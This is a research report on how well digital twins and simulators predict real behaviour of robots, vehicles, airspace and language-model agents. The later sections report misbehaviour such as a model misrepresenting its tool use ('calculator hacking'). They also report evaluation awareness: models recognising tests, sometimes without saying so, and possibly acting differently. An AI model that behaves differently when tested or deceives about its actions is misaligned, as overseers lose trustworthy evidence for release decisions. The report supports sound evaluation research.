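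real score = 0.75 × simulated score − 10

A fourth policy with a simulated score of 70% would then have a predicted real score of 42.5%. But the correction needs real trials first, and it fails far outside their range. For example, it would predict a real score below zero for a simulated score of 10%.

In two real studies, simulation misestimated success rates but usually identified the better policy. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones, with one exception, but the comparison between policies gave the same result in simulation as in reality. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation identified the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulation greatly overestimated the second policy, but choosing that policy would have lowered the real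 success rate by only 5 points. Both studies tested single robots.

A few real trials can also correct the results of a large simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with a simulated one from the same starting position. If the paired simulated trials succeed 22 percentage points more often than the real ones, the tester subtracts 22 points from the success rate measured over thousands of further simulated runs. This helps only if the simulated and real results in each pair tend to agree. To make them agree more often, the researchers average the results of 20 simulated runs that start from slightly different positions within a 2-centimetre square.

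### Failing for the same reasons

A resilience test also needs disturbances to do about as much relative damage in the twin as in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measures this for each policy with

sensitivity = (best score − score under this disturbance) ÷ (best score − worst score)

The best and worst scores are the policy's highest and lowest across all disturbances. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time when the lighting changes, 50% when somebody rewords its instructions, 40% when objects move and 20% when the objects are unfamiliar. Its sensitivities to these disturbances are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

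The researchers compared five policies on nine tabletop tasks, using real robots and three simulators. On the real robots, the policies were most sensitive to unfamiliar objects, with an average sensitivity of 1, followed by moved objects at 0.68. The simulator REALM gave similar values of 1 and 0.64, but VLA-Arena gave 0.30 and 1, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness first. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance of the scene changed. Testers therefore have to check a simulator separately for each kind of disturbance.

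Each measure supports a different decision.

| Measure | Decision it supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Whether to rely on a forecast for one flight or delivery | Too little variety |
| Distance between distributions | Whether random scenarios have the right mix of common and rare cases | Rare events that happen together |
| Coverage | How much safety margin to leave | Ranges too wide to be useful |
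| Rank correlation | Which agent to choose | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Mean bias error | Whether scores need correcting before a pass mark applies | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Sensitivity to each disturbance | Which weakness to fix first | The overall level of performance |

### How well the airspace twin matches the records

Pepper and colleagues report validation results for descending Boeing 737-800s. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the airspace, and descent is the hardest phase to model because it depends heavily on local rules and airline procedures.

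The first check covered the twin's single most likely path. The researchers simulated a week of traffic from July 2019 with both the twin and BADA, starting each aircraft from its recorded position and giving it the recorded instructions. The twin's mean absolute error was 16.8 knots for airspeed, against 23.0 for BADA, and 566 feet per minute for the rate of descent, against 1,009.

The twin is clearly better than BADA, but its errors are still large. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the minimum vertical separation. The week falls within July to September 2019, the period Keane and colleagues give for the twin's training data. Even if the team kept that week's flights out of training, they took place in the same season and under the same procedures as the training flights, so errors might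 be larger in another year.

The second check, of variety, compared randomly generated descents with recorded descents that the researchers had kept out of training. For descent time, the KS distance was 0.158 and the Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds. Keane and colleagues also report Wasserstein distances for airspeed (2.7 knots at higher altitudes and 4.5 knots at lower ones) and rate of descent (180 and 187 feet per minute, respectively).

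There is no agreed threshold for deciding whether these distances are small enough. BADA cannot serve as a benchmark here because it predicts a single path. Keane and colleagues therefore judge the match by eye and by improvement over their earlier models. Pepper and colleagues expect regulators to set thresholds.

A third check used the training exercises that NATS gives to new controllers. Trainees had completed each of the 31 exercises 32 times on the college's simulator. The researchers started the twin from the same positions, issued the trainees' instructions at the same moments, and compared each aircraft's position in the two simulators every 6 seconds. Instructors had suggested that differences below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would have a negligible effect on the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both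 limits.

This is good evidence that an agent taking the course in the twin faces much the same problems as a trainee. But an average can hide a single aircraft that is far off course, and if two aircraft were each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions, their errors would add up to the whole separation minimum. The check also compares one simulator with another, so it can't show how closely the twin matches real airspace. Keane and colleagues treat it partly as verification, because the college's software supplies known answers for the twin to reproduce.

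### An assurance case

To judge whether the twin is good enough, Keane and colleagues organise results like these into an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim. Safety engineers have used assurance cases for decades, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommends them. Their top-level claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses, chiefly training and testing agents. Four lines of argument and eleven narrower claims support it.

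The first line of argument compares the cleaned data with the real world, and the second compares the twin's replay of past traffic with the cleaned data. The third compares the twin's predictions with the replay. The fourth covers the agents, including whether messages reach them complete and on time. This order helps locate errors. If a replayed aircraft is already in the wrong place, the motion model did not cause the error. But each later comparison uses the data checked in the previous one as its standard, so a mistake in the cleaned data would carry over into the replay and the predictions.

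Each claim comes with the assumptions behind it. For example, the distances above are the evidence for the claim that the twin captures the variety of descending 737-800s. One assumption behind that claim is that airspeed is a relevant quantity, which is justified because the model learns airspeed directly and airspeed indicates how far an aircraft has travelled. An outside expert can then dispute the assumption without redoing the measurements.

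The team also uses GPT-5 to invent traffic scenarios from written requests. The researchers asked for between 2 and 30 aircraft in ten artificial sectors and checked whether the results met the request. GPT-5 reached their pass mark of 100% after software pointed out its errors and let it try again. This test does not show whether the invented traffic resembles a real day, which needs separate evidence.

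The case lists the evidence Keane and colleagues still need to produce, and they do not yet claim that the twin has passed. It does not cover safety, security or ethics. They also question their own assumption that people can assess the twin separately from the agents, because the two together might behave in ways that neither would alone.

### What past records cannot prove

The checks on real traffic used instructions that controllers gave, but an agent under test may give different ones. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) explain why collecting more records cannot close this gap. They call a twin correct if it produces the same distribution of outcomes as the real system for every starting point and every sequence of actions. Records contain only the outcomes of actions that somebody took, so even an unlimited number of them cannot prove a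 twin correct without further assumptions.

Suppose the manager of a hardware shop orders extra screws whenever a builder mentions a big job, and nobody records the conversation. In the records, large orders come before high sales. A twin fitted to these records will reproduce past weeks well. It will also predict high sales for an agent that always orders extra, although a full storeroom does not make customers buy more screws. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that an unrecorded factor, here the builder's job, affects both the action and the outcome.

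Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose the shop ordered extra in 80% of comparable weeks, sold 70 crates on average in those weeks, and can never sell more than 100. In the other 20% of weeks, an extra order would have led to sales somewhere between 0 and 100. If the shop had ordered extra every week, its average sales would therefore have been between

0.8 × 70 = 56 and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76

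A twin that predicts 85 must be wrong. One that predicts 65 passes, but it could still be wrong.

The range widens as the action becomes rarer. If the shop had ordered extra in only 10% of weeks, the range would run from 7 to 97 and catch almost no errors. This is a serious limit for testing agents, because the strategies that most need testing are often ones people seldom tried. Cornish and colleagues developed a version of this method for longer sequences of actions and used it with records from intensive-care patients to look for errors in a simulator of human physiology.

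Experiments can avoid confounding. For example, the shop could toss a coin each week to decide whether to order extra, so the conversation with the builder would no longer affect the order. Confounding also disappears if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, an assumption Cornish and colleagues consider reasonable in some areas of physics and engineering. The airspace does not fully meet this condition, because an aircraft's climb depends partly on its mass, which the records don't include.

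### Agents that adapt, and systems that do not exist yet

The National Academies find that methods for assessing fidelity are mature for some physical equations that describe one part of a system, but less developed for models fitted to data and for systems with many interacting parts. A twin of a group of agents in a market usually involves both. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that researchers rarely have records of how a whole society behaved over time to compare with a simulation.

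When the real system will consist of AI agents, testers can put the same agents, with the same models and instructions, into the twin. The modelling errors then come from everything around the agents, such as customers, suppliers and other firms' agents. But the agents will change when a developer updates the underlying model. Keane and colleagues require separate evidence for each language model that generates scenarios, and the same rule would make sense for agents under test.

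Simulated people need their own checks. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a simulated customer should make every request in its script and no others, and keep a consistent character. The same agent should score about the same when it repeats the test. People also judge how natural the conversations seem, but their judgments do not replace the other checks. The paper does not assume that a simulated customer that passes is equivalent to a real one.

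A simulated population can also be too uniform. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) proposes comparing the variety among simulated people with the variety in a real population. If real customers wait between one day and two weeks to complain about a late parcel, but every simulated customer waits three days, the test will miss the early and late complaints.

A twin that has been checked only on normal days may be less reliable in a resilience test, because its agreement with the real system may weaken during a disturbance. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) used language-model agents to simulate people's daily activities. When the agents were grounded in real data, the correlation with the target activity patterns was 0.91 for normal days and 0.84 for a heatwave. Without that grounding, the correlations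 were 0.53 and 0.35.

If the system does not exist yet, there are no records of it. The National Academies point out that a twin relies more heavily on its model when data are scarce. Before the ten shops deploy their agents, testers can still check the parts separately, for example by comparing simulated delivery times with the suppliers' past deliveries. They can also borrow from pattern-oriented modelling, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) discusses. This method from ecology checks a model against several observed patterns at once. A model might match average prices in a similar market by luck, but it is less likely to match price swings, order sizes and the frequency of shortages as well.

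Testers can then try different values for whatever they cannot measure. If splitting orders between the suppliers prevents shortages whether prices respond to demand quickly or slowly, the shops can adopt that rule without knowing the true speed. If the best rule depends on the speed, testers learn that the shops should measure it in a small trial.

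## How faithful must a twin be to predict what happens outside it?

A twin makes a long forecast out of many short ones. In a rollout (one run of the simulation forward in time), it predicts next week's stock in the ten hardware shops, uses that prediction to work out the week after, and so on. An error in the first week therefore affects every later prediction. How accurate the twin has to be depends largely on whether errors shrink or grow from week to week.

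### How small errors grow

In the simplest case, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a fresh error d:

new error = a × old error + d

Suppose a twin starts with no error, and each step multiplies its existing error by a and then adds d, which is 0.01. If a is 0.9, the error is about 0.09 after 20 steps and never passes 0.1, however long the rollout lasts. If a is 1.1, the error is about 0.57 after 20 steps and 4.4 after 40. The two twins are equally accurate over one step, so a tester who checks only one-step forecasts cannot tell them apart.

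Improving the model also helps less when errors grow from step to step. If a forecast is useful while its error stays below 0.1, and existing errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, the twin gives 7 useful steps. Halving the new error added at each step extends this to only 11.

Interaction between agents can raise the factor by which the twin's error is multiplied each week from 0.9 to 1.1. If the twin overestimates one shop's stock by 10 crates, the simulated agent orders less than the real one, and a week later the error has shrunk to 9 crates. Now suppose the shops stand in a ring, and each agent also holds one extra crate for every ten extra that a neighbour holds. If the twin overestimates every shop's stock by 10 crates, a week later each shop is off by 11 crates, 9 from its own error and 1 from each neighbour.

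Even if the twin is 10 crates out for one shop and right about the other nine, the total error grows by 10% a week, and after 20 weeks the twin is off by an average of 6.7 crates per shop. A tester who checked each shop separately, with its neighbours' true stock filled in, would measure a factor of 0.9 and expect errors to die out.

The direction of the errors also matters. If the twin overestimates every second shop and underestimates the rest, neighbouring errors partly cancel and the factor falls to 0.7. Errors are less likely to cancel when all ten agents are built on the same model, because a twin that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others in the same direction.

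### Choosing well with an inaccurate twin

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this kind of error growth in networks of 8 to 64 simulated agents, which are equations rather than language models. In "consensus" networks, where each agent moves its value towards its neighbours' values, a small difference between two runs shrinks by about 9% per step. In oscillator networks, where each agent repeats a cycle and adjusts its timing to its neighbours, the difference stays the same size. In chaotic networks, it grows by about 20% per step.

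The researchers trained a neural network as a twin of each system, then built a monitor, PAV-Twin, to warn when a forecast is likely to fail. Most monitors use recent errors and disagreement among several copies of the twin. PAV-Twin also estimates how errors will spread. It calculates how much a small change in any agent's current state would change each agent's next state, then multiplies these effects together over the steps of the forecast.

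A monitor that flags every failing forecast and nothing else scores 1. On oscillator networks larger than those in training, PAV-Twin scored 0.13 higher than a monitor given the network's layout but no information about how errors spread. When the layout was also of a type not seen in training, the gain was 0.09. In consensus networks, where errors die out anyway, PAV-Twin did slightly worse than the other monitor. It therefore missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which was a gain in every kind of network.

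Information about how errors spread helped most when the oscillators were moderately linked. PAV-Twin, the monitor that used this information, did worse than its rival when there were no links. As the links grew stronger, its advantage rose to a peak of about 0.20 and then fell. When Nguyen and Nguyen gave the rival the same information in a separate experiment, PAV-Twin's advantage fell from about 0.09 to 0.04, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. Developers could therefore probably get most of the benefit by adding this information to the monitors they already have.

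The twin's other task was to choose a change to the network, such as removing a link or an agent, that would help the oscillators synchronize. The researchers compared a rule that picks the change with the best predicted outcome against one that picks the change whose effects the twin can track most accurately. They measured each rule's regret, which is how far its choice fell short of the best one available.

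| Rule for choosing a change | Regret with the full twin | Regret with a simplified twin |
|---|---|---|
| Best predicted outcome | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Most accurate tracking | 0.056 | 0.173 |
| Random choice | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Choosing the change with the best predicted outcome in the simplified twin achieved about four fifths of the possible gain over a random choice. Choosing the change the twin predicted most accurately did worse than a random choice, probably because the easiest changes to predict are often poor ones. For instance, oscillators that lose their links may be easy to predict but cannot synchronize. The two rules differed little in consensus networks, and in the chaotic networks the available changes made too little difference to compare the rules.

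The experiment shows that a twin can predict the course of events inaccurately and still identify a good option, so testers should check its choices directly. Accuracy may still matter, since the full twin chose better than the simplified one. The "real" system was itself the simulator that supplied the twin's training data. The regrets therefore measure how well one program can stand in for another, and a physical network could differ from both. All the agents in a network also served a single collective goal.

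### Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour

OpenAI has checked its simulations against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave once the public can use it. They call it Deployment Simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
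2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another language model to count the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool.
5. After release, make the same count on real conversations with the new model.

The design resembles a test of one airspace sector surrounded by recorded traffic. The new model's reply is simulated, but everything before it really happened. The run also ends after one reply, so errors cannot build up.

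The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 the same as a rise from 100 to 200.

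In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger, according to OpenAI. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

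The method was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For disallowed content, such as hate speech, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. Deployment Simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included other kinds of misbehaviour. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and a method that is right 70% of the time would get at least 12 of 13 right in about 6% of attempts. Across all 27 cases of disallowed content, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

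Deployment Simulation compared less favourably with a simple forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average, because many rates barely changed. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when behaviour changes a lot, but a developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

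To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

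The simulation's forecasts were less accurate with older public conversations. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. With WildChat, it identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough first check, but not to estimate the rate of a particular problem precisely.

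OpenAI also tried the method on agents that use tools. It took about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent, and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. To keep the responses realistic, OpenAI gave this simulator the original session, the project's code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, it picked the simulated session as the real one in 11.6% of pairs if the simulator lacked these aids and in 49.5% if it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

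Sessions that pass this test look realistic, but they could still lead to the wrong forecast. OpenAI also reran GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions and got rates of misbehaviour just about within the margin of error of the real ones. That is better evidence, although the rerun reproduced the behaviour of a model already in use, not a new one.

All of this evidence concerns single models. The simulation checks one reply at a time, but a coordination failure usually requires several agents acting in turn. Putting a new model in a group would also change what the other agents write, so conversations recorded with the old model would be a poorer guide to how the group would behave. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but a single rare failure, such as a supply chain collapse, could matter more than thousands of minor lies.

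### The same robot in simulation and in reality

Robotics provides more direct comparisons of the same policy in simulation and in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see. *WorldComposer* (2026) builds "digital cousins", scenes that resemble a real one without copying it exactly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three existing simulators (REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER) with real robot arms. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a car and a four-legged robot, each running one policy.

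| Simulator | What the researchers compared with reality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Scores of eight robot-arm policies | 0.989 |
| *WorldComposer* | Success rates of four policies on three tasks | 0.91 |
| REALM | Success rates of five robot-arm policies | 0.785 |
| VLA-Arena | The same five policies | 0.725 |
| SIMPLER | The same five policies | 0.402 |
| Driving simulator of Luo and colleagues | Distance to the nearest vehicle, in 138 scenes at junctions | 0.995 |
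| Four-legged robot simulator of Luo and colleagues | Error in following 200 speed commands | 0.07 |

The robot-arm correlations measure how well a simulator separates good policies from bad ones, while the driving correlation measures how well it separates close encounters from distant ones for a single policy. The driving result therefore does not show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly. Part of the driving agreement is also built in, because the simulator reconstructs each scene from a recording, so a junction that is crowded in the recording is crowded in the simulation.

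A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If one succeeds 10% of the time and another 90%, even a crude simulator will rank them correctly, but if all of them succeed about half the time, small errors can reverse the order. A correlation of 0.99 on a varied set of policies is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can rank two policies with similar success rates, which developers often need to do.

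The real results are uncertain too. *A Practical Recipe* used 11,800 simulated attempts but only 1,115 real ones. Each policy had five real attempts per task under each kind of disturbance, or about 45 over nine tasks. With 45 attempts, a real success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some of the disagreement between simulated and real results may come from the real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025), which also reports a strong correlation, uses 20 real attempts per policy in each environment.

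Details of individual objects made little difference to how the policies ranked. In REALM, replacing the banana in one task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber each changed the success rates but not the order of the policies. The choice of simulator mattered more, which the researchers attribute to how realistically each one renders and simulates the whole scene.

Training each policy on a few demonstrations in the REALM simulator raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.785 to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. After twenty, the policies' pattern of weaknesses matched the real pattern less well than with no training, probably because the policies had adapted to the simulator's quirks. The same could happen to purchasing agents that train for too long in one twin.

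### What a correlation is worth

Luo and colleagues calculated how much real testing a simulation can save. Their method also corrects a large simulation with a small number of paired tests. If n tests have both a real and a simulated result, k have only a simulated one, and ρ is the correlation between the two, the variance of the estimate is

(V ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n))

where V is the variance of the real results. Suppose a tester has 100 paired tests and 900 simulated ones. With a correlation of 0.995, the estimate is as precise as one from about 920 real tests. With 0.9, it is worth about 370, and with 0.5 only about 130. With the 0.07 of the four-legged robot, the 900 simulated tests add almost nothing.

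In the driving study, 138 real scenes and 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real scenes. For the four-legged robot, the researchers used 50 of the real tests to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. A poor simulator can therefore become useful if its errors follow a pattern that can be learned from a few real trials.

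Luo and colleagues point out that this approach estimates average performance, not the worst cases that matter most for safety. It also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet. For the ten shops, it could improve an estimate of average weekly deliveries but would not show how bad the worst week might be.

### False alarms and false confidence on the road

A driving simulator produces false alarms if it is harsher than reality and false confidence if it is gentler. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found errors in both directions in one simulator. The researchers trained a controller for stunts such as J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. They used the simulator to find safer conditions for testing on a real vehicle, then compared measurements from the simulator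 and the vehicle.

The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real car's peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its peak roll, which is how far the body tips sideways. Testers relying on the simulator might therefore reject safe manoeuvres if they set a limit on acceleration, or approve manoeuvres that would tip the car over if they set a limit on roll. Only comparing the simulated data with the real data revealed the problem.

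Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a small self-driving car on indoor tracks with obstacles:

- The car, the track and the camera images were all simulated.
- A real car drove, but its software received simulated images.
- A real car drove and used its own camera, with virtual obstacles added to the images.
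- Everything was real.

Only the real car with virtual obstacles reproduced the failures seen in the fully real tests. Errors in the car's visual input changed its behaviour more than errors in its motion, so refining only the simulated car's physics would have missed the larger problem. The study used a model car indoors, and the relative effects of these errors could differ for a full-size car at speed.

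More realistic images also helped in *Cam2Sim* (2026), which tested the same driving software in reality, in an ordinary simulator, and in that simulator with images reconstructed from real scenes. In the ordinary simulator, the car never completed the course, which was a false alarm. With the reconstructed images, it completed every run and stayed closer to its real path. The researchers call these results preliminary.

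Most research does not trace how a simulator's errors affect test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, measured more than one of the following: how well the sensor data matched, how the driving software behaved, how the vehicle moved, and whether the outcome was safe. A study that measures only image quality may show that a simulator looks more realistic, but not that a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road.

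### Simulated customers are easier than real ones

For language-model agents, the best evidence comes from comparing simulated customers with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

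The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People often wrote short messages and revealed information a little at a time, whereas a simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong.

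Using a more capable model did not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people did no better, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of their instructions. When the team wrote a prompt based on its own findings, some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall match fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the team's scale from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

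τ-bench's scores also differed from the customers' judgments. The benchmark marks a task as a success if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the marked failures to be successes, and a third of the marked successes to be failures or only partly successful. A twin could therefore predict the benchmark's score perfectly and still predict customer satisfaction poorly.

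*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the agent and participants recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100% with simulated customers. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States.

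The errors within individual difficulty levels were much larger than this small gap. Tasks that always failed with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The average gap across the six levels, weighted by the number of attempts, was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

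The simulation also matched some people better than others. Among US participants, the average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer comparing two agents could mistake a difference of that size for a real improvement.

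In both experiments, people acted out a customer's instructions. Real customers, who spend their own money and can give up and shop elsewhere, may be even harder to please.

### Is more detail always better?

The case for adding detail is that nobody knows beforehand which details matter, so a tester who leaves one out may miss a failure that depends on it. *Cam2Sim* gave the wrong result until its images became more realistic, and differences between the simulated and live settings caused OpenAI's worst errors. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiment, the full twin chose better than the simplified one.

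By contrast, the National Academies ask only that a twin be fit for its purpose. The robot policies ranked in the same order when researchers swapped the banana for other objects, and the simplified twin still led to good choices when researchers selected by predicted outcome. Detail also costs money. If a more detailed simulation costs ten times as much to run, the same budget pays for a tenth of the runs, and the margin of error from chance becomes about three times as wide. Extra sophistication does not guarantee accuracy either, as researchers found when they used more capable language models to play customers.

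How faithful a twin must be depends on the decision it informs, as the ten hardware shops show. Suppose each supplier can actually ship 600 crates a week, but the twin's limit is 900. If all ten shops order their combined 1,000 crates from the cheaper supplier, the twin predicts a shortage of 100 crates in the first week, while the real shortage would be 400. If the shops split their orders evenly between the suppliers, the twin correctly predicts no shortage. The twin is therefore accurate enough for choosing between the two rules, as it would be with any limit below 1,000 crates. But a manager who used it to decide how much emergency stock to hold would buy far too little.

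The evidence suggests that a twin needs only as much fidelity as the decision requires, provided testers compare it with reality to find out which details matter. A simulator that looks convincing can be badly wrong, as the stunt simulator was. Choosing between agents that differ widely needs the least fidelity. Applying a pass mark needs more, because the scores themselves must be accurate, and forecasting rare failures over long rollouts needs the most, because small errors have time to grow.

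### Agents that work for different principals

None of these comparisons tested agents with different principals both in a twin and in real use. Nguyen and Nguyen's agents shared one goal, OpenAI simulated one model's replies, and the robot studies used one policy at a time. Magistrali and Shani's model predicted how larger groups of language-model agents would behave, but those groups existed only in simulation.

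Road traffic comes closer because every driver has a separate destination, but simulators often leave out the drivers' responses to one another. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates real junctions and has all the other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the tested car does. The recorded traffic around a simulated airspace sector has the same weakness. Running the comparison entirely in real traffic is also difficult, since nobody can bring the same drivers back to the same junction and have them react as they did before.

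Luo and colleagues compared simulations in which the road users around a car follow fixed paths with simulations in which they respond. Results from the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 for how far the car strayed from its expected path near long vehicles, but only 0.43 for how often it came within a second of a collision at junctions. These figures come from different kinds of scene, but they suggest that simulations with fixed paths predict interactions poorly. The comparison does not show which version was closer to real traffic, because both were simulations.

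In the customer experiments, simulated customers were more patient and forthcoming than people. This matters when the two sides have different interests, as when a customer wants a refund that the shop's rules may not allow. If simulated suppliers were similarly accommodating, a twin would overstate how well the agents of rival firms coordinate.

Even if the twin runs the same model as a rival firm's agent, the firm's instructions, stock levels and spending limits are usually private, and the firm can change them without notice. If ten shops have rival owners, a tester could reasonably report which ordering rule did better under several assumptions about the other agents. Forecasting how many crates the shops will be short next month would need evidence that none of these studies provides.

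## Do agents behave differently when they can tell it is a test?

A forecast of how ten rival shops' agents will trade is useful only if the agents act in the twin as they would in real trading. Engineers rarely have this problem with physical systems, since a bridge bends the same way under test lorries as under traffic of the same weight. But a language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, and that text can contain signs of a test, such as invented company names, an inbox without junk mail or a question laid out like an exam.

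Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition makes a test result misleading only if it changes how the model acts. Test results can affect whether a model is released. The think tank IAPS explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release decisions to risk thresholds, and that tests inform those thresholds.

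### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, and human reviewers scored 0.996. Plain conversations were harder to classify, and the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 while people scored 0.81. All the models labeled too many transcripts as tests, and being asked the question sometimes made them suspect a test.

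Reading a model's reasoning can show whether it suspects a test without hinting that there is one. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second model can search these for remarks about tests or grading, which OpenAI calls metagaming. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words.

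Researchers who can inspect a model's internal signals don't have to rely on what it says. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier read these signals in six open-weight models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. The signals contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result does not prove that the models use it.

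To find out whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, a tester runs the same task with and without a sign that it is a test and compares what the agent does.

### Replayed conversations and conventional tests

Williams and colleagues used the first two methods to check OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which has a model continue real conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged them.

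| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Judged a test when asked directly | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting the grading) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
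| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
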